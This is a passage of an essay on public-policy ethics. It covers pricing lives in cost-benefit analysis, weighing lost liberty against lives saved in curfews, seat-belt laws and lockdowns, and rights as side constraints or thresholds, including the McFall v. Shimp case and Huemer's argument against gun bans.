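Pricing the deaths matters much more for the greenhouse-gas limits on power plants, which the EPA rolled back in September 2026. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the environmental research institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice what the EPA says the rollback will save. It also estimates that the rollback and the weakening of vehicle standards, some of which is still only proposed, would together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. Bryan Hubbell, who co-wrote it, worked at the EPA for 27 years, as Axios' *The fallout from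 EPA's pollution shift* (2026) notes, so he is defending methods the agency used while he was there. But the estimate of lost health benefits would have to be more than double the true figure for the savings to exceed them.

### Is life beyond price?

Other critics think that agencies should not price deaths at all. Steven Kelman, a scholar of public policy, argued in 1981 that we show how much we value some things by refusing to treat them as for sale, so pricing them lowers their value. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling add that economists find out what people would pay to reduce a risk and then talk as though they had found the value of a life.

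The usual reply is that a government can't avoid a price by refusing to state one. A county that turns down a $30 million guardrail that would save one life has treated $30 million as too much to pay. If it then turns down another at $3 million, residents could compare that decision with a published figure and complain. Officials can make such choices without announcing a price, as Kelman could answer, but they would find it hard to treat people in different towns consistently.

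The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thinks that we need both the ideal that life is priceless and the practice of pricing it. His example is the Mont Blanc tunnel, which engineers built to shorten the journey from Rome to Paris, knowing that about one man would die per kilometre. Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, writes that jurors react badly to this sort of reasoning. Product-liability lawyers advise manufacturers almost never to argue in court that a safer design would have cost too much, because a manufacturer that does so is almost certain to lose. Yet on the economic reading of negligence law, a careful manufacturer may leave out a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents.

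Keating agrees that we must trade safety against other goods, but denies that we must do so at a market rate. Some American safety laws require companies to reduce significant risks as far as is "feasible", meaning until further reductions would threaten the activity's long-run survival. Others require companies to make the activity "safe". Keating defends both standards as fair, arguing that nobody should face a significant risk of death for trivial gains to others.

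This resembles limited aggregation and has a similar advantage, since Keating can reject the VSL without claiming that a life outweighs everything else. But the feasibility standard can allocate safety spending oddly. Suppose that a rich industry could spend $100 million for each worker it saved and still flourish, while a struggling one would shut down if it had to spend $2 million for each. The standard would require the rich industry to spend the $100 million but excuse the struggling one from spending the $2 million. Keating admits that it is awkward for a theory of fairness to let the market decide how much protection people get.

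### Rich and poor, old and young

People with less money will pay less for safety. Studies suggest that a person who earns half as much as another has a VSL roughly a third lower. An agency that used separate figures for rich and poor people could justify putting a dangerous factory in a poor district. Agencies usually avoid this by applying one figure to everybody in the country.

Using the same figure for rich and poor protects poor people well when somebody else pays, as when a company has to cut the pollution from its chimneys, but it can hurt them when they pay themselves. If a landlord must install fire protection that costs $120 per tenant and adds it to the rent, a tenant who would have paid only $80 for it is worse off by her own judgement. She might still be glad of the rule if she had underestimated the danger, but then the argument for it depends on her mistake, not on her willingness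 to pay.

The VSL also treats the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal losses. Some economists prefer to count years of life. Australia publishes a value of AU$5.87 million for a life and AU$253,000 for a year of life. At the yearly value, without discounting, saving someone with ten years left is worth AU$2.53 million, and saving a child with 70 years left is worth about AU$17.7 million. Counting years therefore weakens the case for measures that mostly protect old people, including many limits on air pollution.

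Willingness to pay for a lower risk of death doesn't fall in proportion to the years a person has left. In a 2007 survey of 801 people in Singapore aged 40 and over, those over 70 would pay only about 20 per cent less than average. So anyone who supports the value of a statistical life (VSL) because it reflects people's own valuations should reject a flat value per year, even though years seem closer to what a person loses by dying.

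The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value a child's life at twice an adult's, then went back to using one figure for both in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

### Does anyone count the lost liberty?

In principle, economists can count liberty as they count anything else. Keating quotes the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who would measure how important liberty is to a person by how much she values it. If you would pay $50 a year to keep the freedom to drive at night, a ban on night driving costs you $50 a year, even in a year when you wouldn't have driven at night.

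Official analysts count some burdens of this kind. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes that safety rules sometimes slow travel, and the department puts a value on the lost time. But the department's standard values, listed in *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, cover deaths, injuries and travel time, and do not include a value for losing an option.

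If each net life saved by the hypothetical curfews on private cars is valued at $14.2 million, each change would break even at the value of an hour's driving shown in the last column.

| Change | Net lives saved | Value of lives | Extra hours lost | Break-even value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curfew to midnight | 28 | $398 million | 10 million | $39.76 |
| Midnight to 9 pm | 12 | $170 million | 90 million | $1.89 |
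| 9 pm to 6 pm | −50 | −$710 million | 200 million | None |

If an hour of driving is worth $20, the midnight curfew passes a cost-benefit test but the 9 pm curfew doesn't. The midnight curfew saves lives worth $398 million and costs $200 million in lost driving, for a net benefit of $198 million. If the country has 20 million drivers, that is about $10 per driver. The curfew would therefore fail the test if the average driver would pay more than $10 a year for the freedom to drive after midnight, beyond the value of the trips she would actually make.

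This is a break-even calculation. The analyst works out how large the value of liberty would have to be to change the decision, without having to measure its actual value. Here that threshold is so low that a government couldn't defend the curfew without considering the value of liberty. If the threshold had been $10,000 per driver, an opponent would have needed a much stronger argument.

Willingness to pay is still a poor measure of what some people lose. A rich man who likes empty roads might pay $500 to keep driving at night, while a cleaner who needs her car to get home from work might manage only $10. The answer also depends on the question, since someone who would pay $10 to keep an option might want $1,000 to give it up. Asking what she would pay assumes she has to buy the option from the state, while asking what she would accept assumes it is already hers. People who believe in a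 presumption of liberty will think the second question is right, and the break-even figure can't show that they are wrong.

The same method also counts what other people would pay to restrict her. If a million people disapprove of young women going out at night and would each pay $20 to stop it, an analyst who simply adds up willingness to pay must count $20 million in favour of the curfew, though most people who care about liberty would count none of it.

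Rules that protect people only from themselves raise a further problem. Suppose that leaving off a seat belt on short trips adds 1 in 100,000 to a driver's yearly risk of death. At the official VSL, avoiding that risk is worth $142. If she knows the risk and still leaves the belt off, either going without it is worth more than $142 to her or she cares less about the risk than the average person does. In both cases, a law that makes her buckle up leaves her worse off by the standard that economists use to justify the VSL. They can still defend the law if she has misjudged the risk or if her death would harm others.

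A break-even figure can also help separate two objections that are easy to confuse. The Nebraska speaker's imaginary law would make every driver swallow a safety tablet twice a day, and would save 20,000 lives a year. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth $284 billion. Divided among 200 million drivers, that is $1,420 per driver a year, or just under $2 a tablet. An opponent who thinks drivers would pay $3 to skip each tablet is disputing premise 3, and might change her mind if she learned they would pay only ten cents. Someone who would oppose the law however little drivers would pay to skip a tablet is relying on premise 4.

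## What is lost when liberty is restricted, and can the loss be weighed?

The midnight curfew fails a cost-benefit test if the average driver values the freedom to drive at night at more than about $10 a year. To judge whether it is worth more than that, we need to know what people lose when a law takes it away. Some philosophers have tried to measure liberty directly, without asking what people would pay for it.

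### Why liberty has no unit

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) held that a person is freer the wider the area in which nobody interferes with them. This suggests measuring liberty by counting the options that other people leave open, but there is no natural way to count them. A ban on driving after midnight closes one option if we treat "driving at night" as a single option, but thousands if we count each destination separately, such as the hospital or a sister's house, and more still if we count each route.

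We could weight options by their importance. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* questions what a total of liberty would then add to the simpler idea that people should have the particular freedoms that matter. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls thought it added nothing. For them, saying that people should have more liberty is shorthand for saying which liberties they should have.

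Obstacles are hard to compare too. Hillel Steiner counts people as unfree only when others make an action physically impossible, so a driver who risks a $100 fine for leaving her belt off is still free to leave it off. Ian Carter replies that the fine removes a combination of actions. She can drive unbelted or spend her $100 on dinner, but if the police catch her, she can't do both. This explains why a bigger fine restricts her more, but not how big a fine would restrict her as much as a night in jail.

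We can still rank some restrictions without a unit of liberty. A 9 pm curfew rules out everything a midnight curfew does, and more, so it takes away more liberty however we count. We can't rank a belt law against a curfew this way, because they rule out different options. Berlin thought that people must weigh liberty against justice, happiness and security anyway, though he denied that anyone could do it by calculation. He observed that we make children go to school because we think ignorance is worse for them than the compulsion, but that comparison is easy because the two harms are so unequal.

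### Options, control and standing

A restriction can take away an option, control over one's life (autonomy), or one's standing as someone who decides for herself. A seat belt law takes away the option of riding unbelted, which few people's plans depend on. People who lose enough options, though, also lose autonomy. Missing one trip rarely matters much, but someone forbidden to leave home for months can't run a business or look after a parent across town.

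A restriction can lower people's standing even if it takes away none of their options. Suppose a law confines everyone over 70 because the government doesn't trust them to judge risks. A bedridden woman of 80 couldn't have gone out anyway, but she can still object that the state has declared her unfit to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "ability-independent" value of freedom.

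Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. They also think that interference under proper democratic control need not make anyone unfree. On this view, a lockdown takes less freedom from people if a legislature can amend or end it than if a governor who answers to nobody imposes it, even if the same shops are closed.

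### What makes a restriction heavier

Other things being equal, a restriction is heavier when it affects something central to people's lives, when the state uses more coercive means, when it binds more people or lasts longer, and when nobody can avoid it.

| | Buckling a belt | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | Riding unbelted matters little to most people | Work, worship, friends and family |
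| Means | Usually a fine | From advice to fines or force |
| People bound | Everyone who rides in a car | Everyone in the area |
| Duration | Every journey, indefinitely | Most of the day, for weeks |
| Ways to avoid it | Walk or take a train | Few, without an exemption |

A stay-at-home order is clearly the heavier restriction in that it limits activities more central to people's lives and is harder to avoid. But a seat belt law may bind just as many people, and it never ends. Unlike the other features, the number of people bound increases the total burden without making anyone's own burden worse. Contractualists, who compare individual complaints, would leave it out.

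### Person-hours per death prevented

One way to combine some of these features is to multiply the number of people a rule binds by the hours it binds them, then divide by the number of deaths it prevents. Grill writes in *Individual liberty in public health* that belt laws may save thousands of lives a year in a medium-sized state. The figures below assume 2,000, and the other numbers are invented. They also assume that everybody rides in a car for an hour a day and that the stay-at-home order covers 16 waking hours a day for eight weeks.

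| | Belt law, one year | Stay-at-home order |
|---|---|---|
| People bound | 30 million | 30 million |
| Hours each | 365 | 896 |
| Total person-hours | 10.95 billion | 26.9 billion |
| Deaths prevented | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Person-hours per death prevented | 5.5 million | 1.3 million |

By this measure, the belt law restricts people about four times as much as the confinement order for each death it prevents. Hardly anyone would believe that, because the measure counts an hour in a belt the same as an hour of confinement. If an hour of confinement is more than about four times as bad, the order is the heavier restriction per death prevented, and most people would probably say it is hundreds of times as bad.

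The result also depends on what we count as restricted. If the burden of a seat belt is only the time spent fastening it, say ten seconds a day, each person loses about one hour a year. The belt law then takes about 15,000 hours of people's time for each death prevented, and the stay-at-home order takes nearly 90 times as many.

Even with better weights, the calculation would leave out a good deal. Many people would wear a belt or stay at home without being told to, and it isn't obvious whether to count their hours. An hour that someone would have spent with a dying parent counts the same as an hour in a shop, and the eighth week alone counts the same as the first. A loss of standing can't be measured in hours at all. Some losses continue after the rule ends. Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025) note in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* that models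 of school closures usually omit lost education, mental distress and the burden on parents, which often fell hardest on poor families, single parents and disabled students.

### Do illness and death take liberty too?

Death removes all of a person's options, and illness often removes some. For this reason, Silva and colleagues argue that public health measures can promote autonomy. Someone could therefore defend a restriction as increasing liberty overall.

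The person-hours give a rough test. Suppose each person saved by the belt law has 40 years left, or about 234,000 waking hours. It takes 5.5 million belted hours to save each of them, so the law increases total liberty if a belt removes less than about 4 per cent of a person's liberty while she wears it, as it surely does. Suppose the people saved by the stay-at-home order are older and have ten years left, or about 58,000 waking hours. The order takes 1.3 million hours for each person saved, so the threshold is again about 4 per cent, and confinement removes much more liberty than that. With these figures, the argument works for the belt law but not for the stay-at-home order.

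Berlin would object to describing better health as more liberty. "A sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed," he wrote, and he distinguished being unable to do something from being unfree to do it. If snow blocks my door, I can't leave, but nobody has taken my freedom. To someone who can't get out, though, it may make little difference whether snow or a policeman is responsible. Other philosophers reject Berlin's distinction, including many who think justice concerns what people are actually able to do and be.

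The objection is also weaker for infectious disease. On one common view, I am unfree whenever another person's action makes me unable to do something. That seems to include a person who catches a fatal virus from a neighbour, but not a driver who skids into a tree. So the lockdown has the better claim to protect liberty from other people, but on these figures it restricts too much liberty to be justified on that ground alone.

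### Trump, presumption or one value among others

Some people give liberty priority over health, as Senator Pullen did when he said that freedom was more important than life. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Grill quotes, held a more careful version of this view. He called personal autonomy a "moral trump card" that always takes precedence over reducing harm to the person herself. A trump in this sense overrides another value regardless of how much of each is at stake. Grill argues against treating liberty this way when a rule benefits the same people it restricts.

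He imagines a state that keeps heroin out of the country without punishing users harshly, while milder drugs remain available. The ban takes away very little liberty and saves many people from addiction. If liberty is a trump, the ban is still wrong. People who find this hard to accept often say that the ban doesn't really limit liberty, because nobody thinking clearly would want heroin or because the loss is trivial.

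Grill has a good reply to the view that some restrictions involve no loss of liberty. Suppose a state bans a drug that is popular with a minority but allows a more dangerous one that is popular with the majority. The ban is unfair, but the benefit to the minority's health narrowly outweighs the unfairness. Even a small loss of liberty should then be enough to make the ban wrong, but we can't count that loss if we have already decided that there was none. The same objection applies to supporters of seat belt laws who say that having to buckle up restricts nobody.

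Treating liberty as a trump also makes a law's justification change too suddenly. Suppose drivers know so little about crashes that they don't really choose to go unbelted. The thousands of lives that a belt law saves then count fully in its favour. But once drivers know slightly more, their choice becomes voluntary enough for the trump to apply, and those lives count for nothing. A defender could avoid the jump by letting the benefits count gradually less as choices become more voluntary. But few choices are fully voluntary, so liberty would then seldom be a trump.

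A state deciding whether to raise the minimum age for riding a moped from 15 to 16 can weigh teenagers' liberty against the accidents the change would prevent. Grill asks why we shouldn't weigh adults' liberty in the same way, since the ability to make decisions develops by degrees. One answer is that we give every adult a vote, however well or badly informed, partly because it would be insulting and dangerous to let officials grade our competence. This is a good reason to treat adults as equals, but it doesn't show that benefits to them should never be weighed against their liberty.

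Grill thinks that moderate writers also treat liberty as a trump without noticing. James Childress and nine colleagues require public health measures to be effective, proportionate and necessary, to infringe liberty as little as possible, and to have a public justification. According to Grill, this could rule out a measure because a less restrictive one exists, even if that one would save fewer lives. This criticism is fair only if "as little as possible" applies whatever the results. If it means choosing the least restrictive of several equally effective measures, following it would not save fewer lives.

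A presumption for liberty, such as the one Director and Freiman apply to lockdowns, avoids most of these problems because the benefits of a rule always count. Powers, Faden and Saghai (2012), in *Liberty, Mill, and the Framework of Public Health Ethics*, deny that every liberty deserves one. They find three classes in Mill:

- Some liberties, such as liberty of conscience, have absolute protection.
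- Others have a presumption in their favour, but society may weigh them against the interests of other people.
- Many choices in buying and selling have neither, so the state may regulate product safety or working conditions if the benefits are good enough.

Powers and colleagues argue that Mill's reasons for protecting liberty apply mainly to choices that shape the course of a life. His examples in *The Subjection of Women* include whether and whom to marry, which profession to enter and how to control one's property. They also quote Ronald Dworkin, who said he had no political right to drive up Lexington Avenue. A city needs a justification for making the street one-way, but not a special one.

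A presumption in favour of liberty matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose officials think a rule is 60 per cent likely to do more good than harm. Without the presumption, that may be enough to justify the rule. If the presumption requires them to be 75 per cent sure, they must leave people free, even though some people may die while officials wait for better evidence.

A stay-at-home order restricts work, education and worship, so it clearly needs to overcome a presumption against restricting liberty. On this reasoning a seat-belt law doesn't, because wearing a belt shapes hardly anybody's life. But Mill also wrote that the individual is sovereign over "his own body and mind", and a belt goes across the driver's body. The Nebraska speaker's safety tablet is a harder case, because it takes a few seconds to swallow and changes nobody's plans, yet many people would want a very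 strong reason before the state made them take it. Powers and colleagues accept that some cases will be borderline, and don't claim to follow Mill in every detail. Still, the tablet example suggests that liberty protects control over one's body as well as the shape of one's life.

Grill thinks that liberty is one value among many, with no priority over the others. He argues that weighing it is more transparent than treating it as a trump, because officials have to explain how many lives they expect to save and how many people they will detain to do it. This is an advantage, but without a unit for measuring lost liberty, officials can choose whichever measure suits them. A supporter of the belt law could count ten seconds a day, and an opponent could count the whole hour. A presumption in favour of liberty gives some protection against this, because officials have to show that a rule is justified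 even on assumptions that favour its opponents. It therefore seems best to keep a presumption for life-shaping choices and control over one's body, and to weigh other liberties without one. Side constraints raise the further question of whether some acts are wrong even when their benefits defeat any presumption.

### The intervention ladder

Officials who can't measure liberty might still rank the methods they could use. The best-known ranking is the "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ethical issues* (2007). From the least intrusive to the most, its rungs are:

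1. Do nothing, or monitor the situation.
2. Provide information.
3. Enable choice, for example by building cycle lanes.
4. Change the default, for example by serving a healthier side dish unless a customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as tax breaks for bicycles.
6. Use disincentives, such as cigarette taxes.
7. Restrict choice, for example by removing unhealthy ingredients from food.
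8. Eliminate choice, for example by isolating infectious patients.

The higher the rung, the stronger the justification has to be. But the Nuffield Council on Bioethics adds that doing nothing also needs a justification, since people may die if a state sets no limits on speed or drink-driving.

The ladder mostly ranks policies by how coercive they are, which is only one of the things that make a restriction burdensome. A seat belt law leaves no legal way to ride unbelted, so it seems to belong on the top rung with compulsory isolation. An official who looked only at the rung would demand as strong a justification for the seat belt law as for confining someone to a room.

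Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*, argues that even the order of the ladder's rungs is unreliable. It ranks cycle lanes as more intrusive than information, although a new lane gives people an option and takes none away. It ranks taxing tobacco above paying smokers to quit, although both encourage quitting. He also argues that the ladder conflicts with the Council's view that several values matter, because a government that starts at the bottom chooses which measures to try first by their effect on liberty alone. If drinking is rising, information may achieve nothing and a higher tax may hit poor people hardest, while shorter opening hours might be fairer and more effective. A government that started at the bottom would shorten opening hours only after the gentler measures had failed.

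The conflict isn't as deep as Dawson thinks. If losing liberty counts against a policy, a greater loss needs a greater benefit to justify it, and other values can still matter. The Council says the ladder isn't a formula, but people do use it to argue for gentler policies. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Council cited in white paper on public health* reports that the British coalition government drew on the ladder in a 2010 White Paper, and Dawson says ministers used it to defend voluntary deals with industry.

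Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, propose a two-sided ladder, on which a measure can count as increasing autonomy or reducing it. This would account for the cycle lanes, but not for the effort that gentler measures require of the people they are meant to help. As the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford points out, a health warning helps only people who act on it, while a smoke-free rule protects everyone in the room. The measures that restrict liberty least may therefore do the least for people who find it hardest to follow advice.

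## Are some rights closed to trade, however many lives are at stake?

A presumption in favour of liberty gives way when a rule does enough good, but many people think some rights are firmer than this. A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Most of us think she may not do it, although four more people would be alive as a result. If the visitor's right is a side constraint, the lives-saved argument fails at premise 4, and would still fail if the organs could save six.

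### Rights as goals and rights as limits

The term "side constraint" comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick's defence of a minimal state. Nozick points out that someone could care only about rights and still sacrifice people. Suppose a mob angry about an unsolved crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and officials could calm it by punishing a person they know to be innocent. That would violate one person's rights but prevent, say, ten equally bad violations. An official who follows what Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims for as few violations as possible, should punish the innocent person. An official who treats the right as a side constraint must refuse, because she would be the one violating it, even though ten other people will suffer.

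Her refusal can look irrational, since she seems to think that violations are terrible and yet allows more of them. Nozick replies that people are separate. When we accept some pain at the dentist to avoid more pain later, the person who suffers also benefits. But when one person is sacrificed for the rest of society, no "social entity" has both the loss and the gain. There are only individual people, and the sacrifice "uses him and benefits the others".

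Thomas Nagel, in an essay collected in *Reading Nozick* (1981), answers that we don't need a social entity to make the comparison, only the belief that it is worse for ten people to be harmed than for one person to suffer a similar harm. Nagel is right, but someone can agree that ten deaths are worse than one and still deny that anybody may kill the one to prevent the ten. Nozick has shown that other people's gains don't compensate the victim, but not that she never has to bear an uncompensated loss. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons is a good reason to protect each of us from sacrifice, but a strong protection that gives way when the stakes are high enough might be sufficient.

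### A cousin's bone marrow

Robert McFall had a rare bone marrow disease and would probably die without a transplant. The only compatible donor found was his cousin, David Shimp. Shimp agreed to donate and then changed his mind, according to *May Tissue Donations Be Compelled*. Quimbee's *McFall v. Shimp* reports that he worried about the anaesthetic, lasting pain, and whether chemicals at his work had damaged his ability to regrow marrow. McFall asked a Pennsylvania court to compel Shimp to donate. The judge, Flaherty (1978), thought Shimp's refusal was morally indefensible but wouldn't order the transplant. McFall died about two weeks later.

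Broadview Press' *A Court Case Examines Whether a Man Can be Forced to Donate* mentions a principle that many ethicists accept and others reject. It holds that we have no duty to help a person in need unless the burden on us is small or our role requires it, as a firefighter's does. This principle can't fully explain the court's decision, because someone who accepts it and thinks that donating marrow is a small burden will conclude that Shimp had a duty to donate, but may still think that a court shouldn't enforce that duty.

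The case is a good test because forcing Shimp to donate would probably have saved McFall's life with little risk to Shimp's, since a healthy donor usually regrows the marrow and is very unlikely to die. A law compelling such donations would also improve nearly everyone's prospects, since anybody might need marrow one day and few people would ever have to give it. Anyone who agrees with the judge must think that Shimp had a claim to control his body that neither of these facts could defeat. Critics could point out that many states have conscripted soldiers, which takes far more from them and puts them in much greater danger. Someone who accepts conscription but rejects forced donation would need to explain the difference, and the likely explanation is that many more lives are at stake in a war.

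American courts also allow some intrusions into the body. In 1957 the Supreme Court upheld a blood test on an unconscious driver after a fatal crash, partly because drunk drivers kill so many people. In 1985 it refused to let Virginia operate on a robbery suspect to recover a bullet, which would have been a much greater intrusion than a blood test.

### Which laws use people?

Few safety laws resemble forced organ removal, as we can see by asking what would happen if the restricted person weren't there. Without the visitor, the surgeon couldn't save her patients, so she is using him. But if a fast driver moved abroad, the roads would be at least as safe as if he had stayed and obeyed the speed limit. The state gets no benefit from his presence and only wants him not to endanger anyone.

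Confiscating a gun is harder to classify. The state doesn't use a woman when it takes her gun, because her inability to fight off an attacker makes nobody safer. But if somebody attacks her, she may die because the state disarmed her. Her complaint is therefore much stronger than a driver's complaint about getting home four minutes late.

The Nebraska speaker's imaginary safety tablet affects a driver's body but doesn't use it for someone else's benefit the way a transplant does. Nozick allows force against a person who threatens others, even innocently, such as a man who has been thrown down a well on top of you. If drivers who skip the tablet kill pedestrians, the state could defend requiring it on similar grounds. People who unknowingly carry a disease raise the same issue. If the tablet protects only the person who swallows it, the law is paternalistic. Nozick admits that his argument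 against sacrificing one person for another needs further steps before it rules out paternalism.

Nozick would still object to many safety laws, because he thinks anyone who accepts side constraints should also accept a general ban on initiating force against people. But he defended side constraints by arguing that the victim gets no "overbalancing good" from her sacrifice. A driver who must obey a speed limit also gets safer roads because everybody else slows down. If the limit improves her prospects overall, the state isn't sacrificing her for others, and the separateness of persons is little basis for her to complain.

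### How many lives are enough?

Rawling, in *Deontology*, distinguishes absolute constraints from threshold constraints, which forbid an act only up to a certain point. Even philosophers known for strict views have been reluctant to call their constraints absolute. In a footnote, Nozick asks whether we may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. John Rawls gave the basic liberties lexical priority over other social goals. This works like alphabetical order, where a word's second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. But Director and Freiman quote his admission that, in general, such an order "cannot be strictly correct".

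Absolute constraints are also hard to apply to risk. Suppose convicting an innocent person is always wrong. No court can be certain of guilt, so a state that allowed no risk of a wrongful conviction would have to stop holding trials. If it accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance in each trial, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction in 5,000 trials is over 99 per cent. Someone who accepts the courts must therefore think it can be right to run a system that will almost certainly convict innocent people.

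The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls himself a "threshold deontologist". Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. On the threshold version, as Alexander describes it in *Deontology at the Threshold*, we may not kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but doing so to save some larger number is permissible, and perhaps obligatory. The threshold is lower when the act prevents something horrible than when it only makes people better off.

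For a measure that costs lives by infringing people's rights, we can write the threshold as a ratio:

*S* ÷ *C* ≥ *t*

*S* is the number of lives it saves, *C* is the number it costs, and *t* is the threshold. A person who wants only the fewest deaths accepts any ratio above 1. An absolutist rejects every ratio, however high. Here are four possible results for a measure that costs 100 lives:

| Lives saved | Net lives saved | Ratio | If *t* = 10 | If *t* = 1,000 |
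|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 1.5 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 999 | 899 | 9.99 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 100,000 | 99,900 | 1,000 | Allowed | Allowed |

With a threshold of 10 lives saved for each life lost, saving one more life can make a forbidden measure acceptable. Whether a measure is acceptable can also depend on an uncertain estimate. If a measure saves 1,000 lives but officials know only that it will cause between 80 and 120 deaths, the ratio could be anything from 8.3 to 12.5.

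Legislators could also get around a threshold by combining measures. Suppose the threshold is 5 lives saved per death caused. One measure saves 300 lives and causes 10 deaths, so it passes. Another saves 100 and causes 50 deaths, so it fails. Together they save 400 lives and cause 60 deaths, a ratio of 6.7, so the package passes. We should therefore test separable parts individually, since otherwise people would die because of a measure that couldn't be justified alone.

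*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) addresses Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Arbitrariness is the less serious charge. A threshold may have no exact number, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. The charge that thresholds are ad hoc is harder to answer, because a threshold seems to conflict with the reason for having the constraint. If five lives can't outweigh one because people are separate, it is hard to see why five million could. Those five million are separate people too, and their survival doesn't compensate the victim.

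One answer is to give the constraint a large but finite weight. Suppose a death the state causes by infringing someone's rights counts as much as ten deaths it fails to prevent. A measure that causes 100 such deaths must then save at least 1,000 people, and the thousandth life can be decisive in the way that one vote can decide a close election. Nozick noticed that a person could turn a constraint into a goal by giving infinite weight to her own violations, though he dismissed such devices as "gimmicky". With a weight of ten instead, the same device produces a threshold, which no longer looks like an exception added to save the theory. But anyone who accepts this answer has to give up the idea that rights are closed to trade and accept that they can be traded at a very high exchange rate.

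Moderate deontologists think that infringing a constraint is sometimes permissible. This also fits Johnson's claim in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* that the constraint still applies to a person who has reached the threshold for permissibly infringing it. That would explain why a state that justifiably takes something from people should take no more than it needs and may owe them compensation.

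### Huemer's case against banning guns

A gun ban might prevent some murders and also leave some people unable to fight off an attacker. Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, argues that such a ban would have to save many times as many lives as it cost. He imagines a killer who breaks into a house, where an accomplice holds the victim down while the killer stabs him. Most people would think the accomplice nearly as bad as a murderer. In another version, the victim reaches for a gun by his bed, but the accomplice grabs it and runs away. Huemer thinks that this is about as bad, and that a government does something similar when it disarms people who would have defended themselves. In shortened form, his argument is:

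1. It is wrong to murder one person, even to prevent several killings.
2. Violating people's right of self-defence, when this will predictably get one of them killed, is morally comparable to murder.
3. So it is wrong to do this, even to prevent several killings.
4. A gun ban would do this to many people.
5. So a gun ban is wrong, even if it prevents several times as many killings as it contributes to.

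Huemer supports the first step with a case much like Nozick's, in which a judge can prevent deadly riots only by convicting an innocent defendant. He doesn't think the right to own a gun is absolute. In *Gun Rights and Noncompliance*, Huemer (2016) says that "perhaps" we may murder one person to prevent a thousand other murders. His threshold therefore seems to lie between several lives and about a thousand. If "many times" means at least ten, a ban that saved 300 people and led to 100 deaths would be wrong.

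The argument is weakest where it moves from the judge to the gun ban. The judge uses the defendant to calm the rioters, whereas a gun ban doesn't use the people it disarms. Suppose three gunmen in a building are about to kill three people, while a fourth person is using her own gun to hold off a man with a knife. Pressing a switch will disable every gun in the building, which will save the three but result in the fourth person's death. Many people who would acquit the innocent defendant would probably press the switch, or at least find the decision much harder. If so, the threshold for taking away someone's protection is lower than for using her.

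The switch disarms all the gunmen. Huemer doubts that a real ban would, because he thinks people who own guns to commit crimes would be the least likely to give them up. But that is an objection to premise 1 of the lives-saved argument, that the measure prevents deaths.

The evidence on that premise is disputed. Huemer cites fifteen American surveys with an average estimate of 1.8 million defensive gun uses a year. Critics reply that when something is rare, a few false reports can greatly inflate the estimate. In a country with 200 million adults, if 1 per cent wrongly say that they used a gun in self-defence last year, the survey will count two million false cases. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer accepts that the evidence on guns is inconclusive, but thinks that this leaves a ban unjustified. If the lives saved and lost may be about equal, someone who wants the fewest deaths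 can't decide, while someone with a high threshold for overriding rights should oppose the ban. *Against Gun Bans and Restrictive Licensing*, by Timothy Hsiao, opposes both measures as a first response even if guns do more harm than good.

### Does a ban make each person safer?

Jeff McMahan and Nicholas Dixon reply that self-defence matters mainly because it keeps people safe. If a ban makes attacks so much rarer that a person is safer without her gun, it protects the more basic right to physical security. McMahan's *A Challenge to Gun Rights* compares a country to a prison. Many prisoners are violent and the guards can't be everywhere, yet the state doesn't let prisoners have guns. McMahan thinks this ban violates nobody's rights as long as each prisoner is safer with guards and no guns than he would be if all prisoners could have guns.

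Dixon also argues that victims of gun crime have rights, which the state has a duty to protect. In *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, Huemer compares the state to a lifeguard, who may have to swim into dangerous water himself but may not force bystanders to do so. He is right that a duty to protect people doesn't permit every way of protecting them, but this doesn't settle whether disarming people is forbidden.

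Huemer accepts that security is the more basic right but denies that a gun ban would make everyone safer. If a woman's estranged husband has beaten her, threatened to kill her and outweighs her by fifty pounds, he will probably win a fight in which neither has a gun. A man who has to walk home through gang territory has a similar problem. The police may not help. In 1972 Ruth Bunnell told the San Jose police that her estranged husband was coming to murder her, and they told her to call back when he arrived. He came forty-five minutes later and stabbed her to death. The courts dismissed a lawsuit over her death, accepting the city's claim that it had no duty to protect her. This weakens the comparison with a prison, where the state disarms people and is supposed to protect them in return.

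Dixon and McMahan could answer that the government doesn't know who these people are, so on its evidence a ban that saves lives overall reduces each citizen's risk. This is an ex ante justification. Huemer calls it the "Ignorance Defense" and answers with the example of a sheriff who tries to prevent riots by fabricating evidence against the owner of a car with a certain licence plate, without knowing who owns it. As far as the sheriff can tell, each villager is more likely to be hurt in the riots than to own that car, so framing the owner lowers everybody's risk, but it still seems wrong. Huemer also asks what the sheriff would have to learn before his plan became wrong, and doubts that the owner's first name or a blurry photograph could make the difference.

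### People in suitcases

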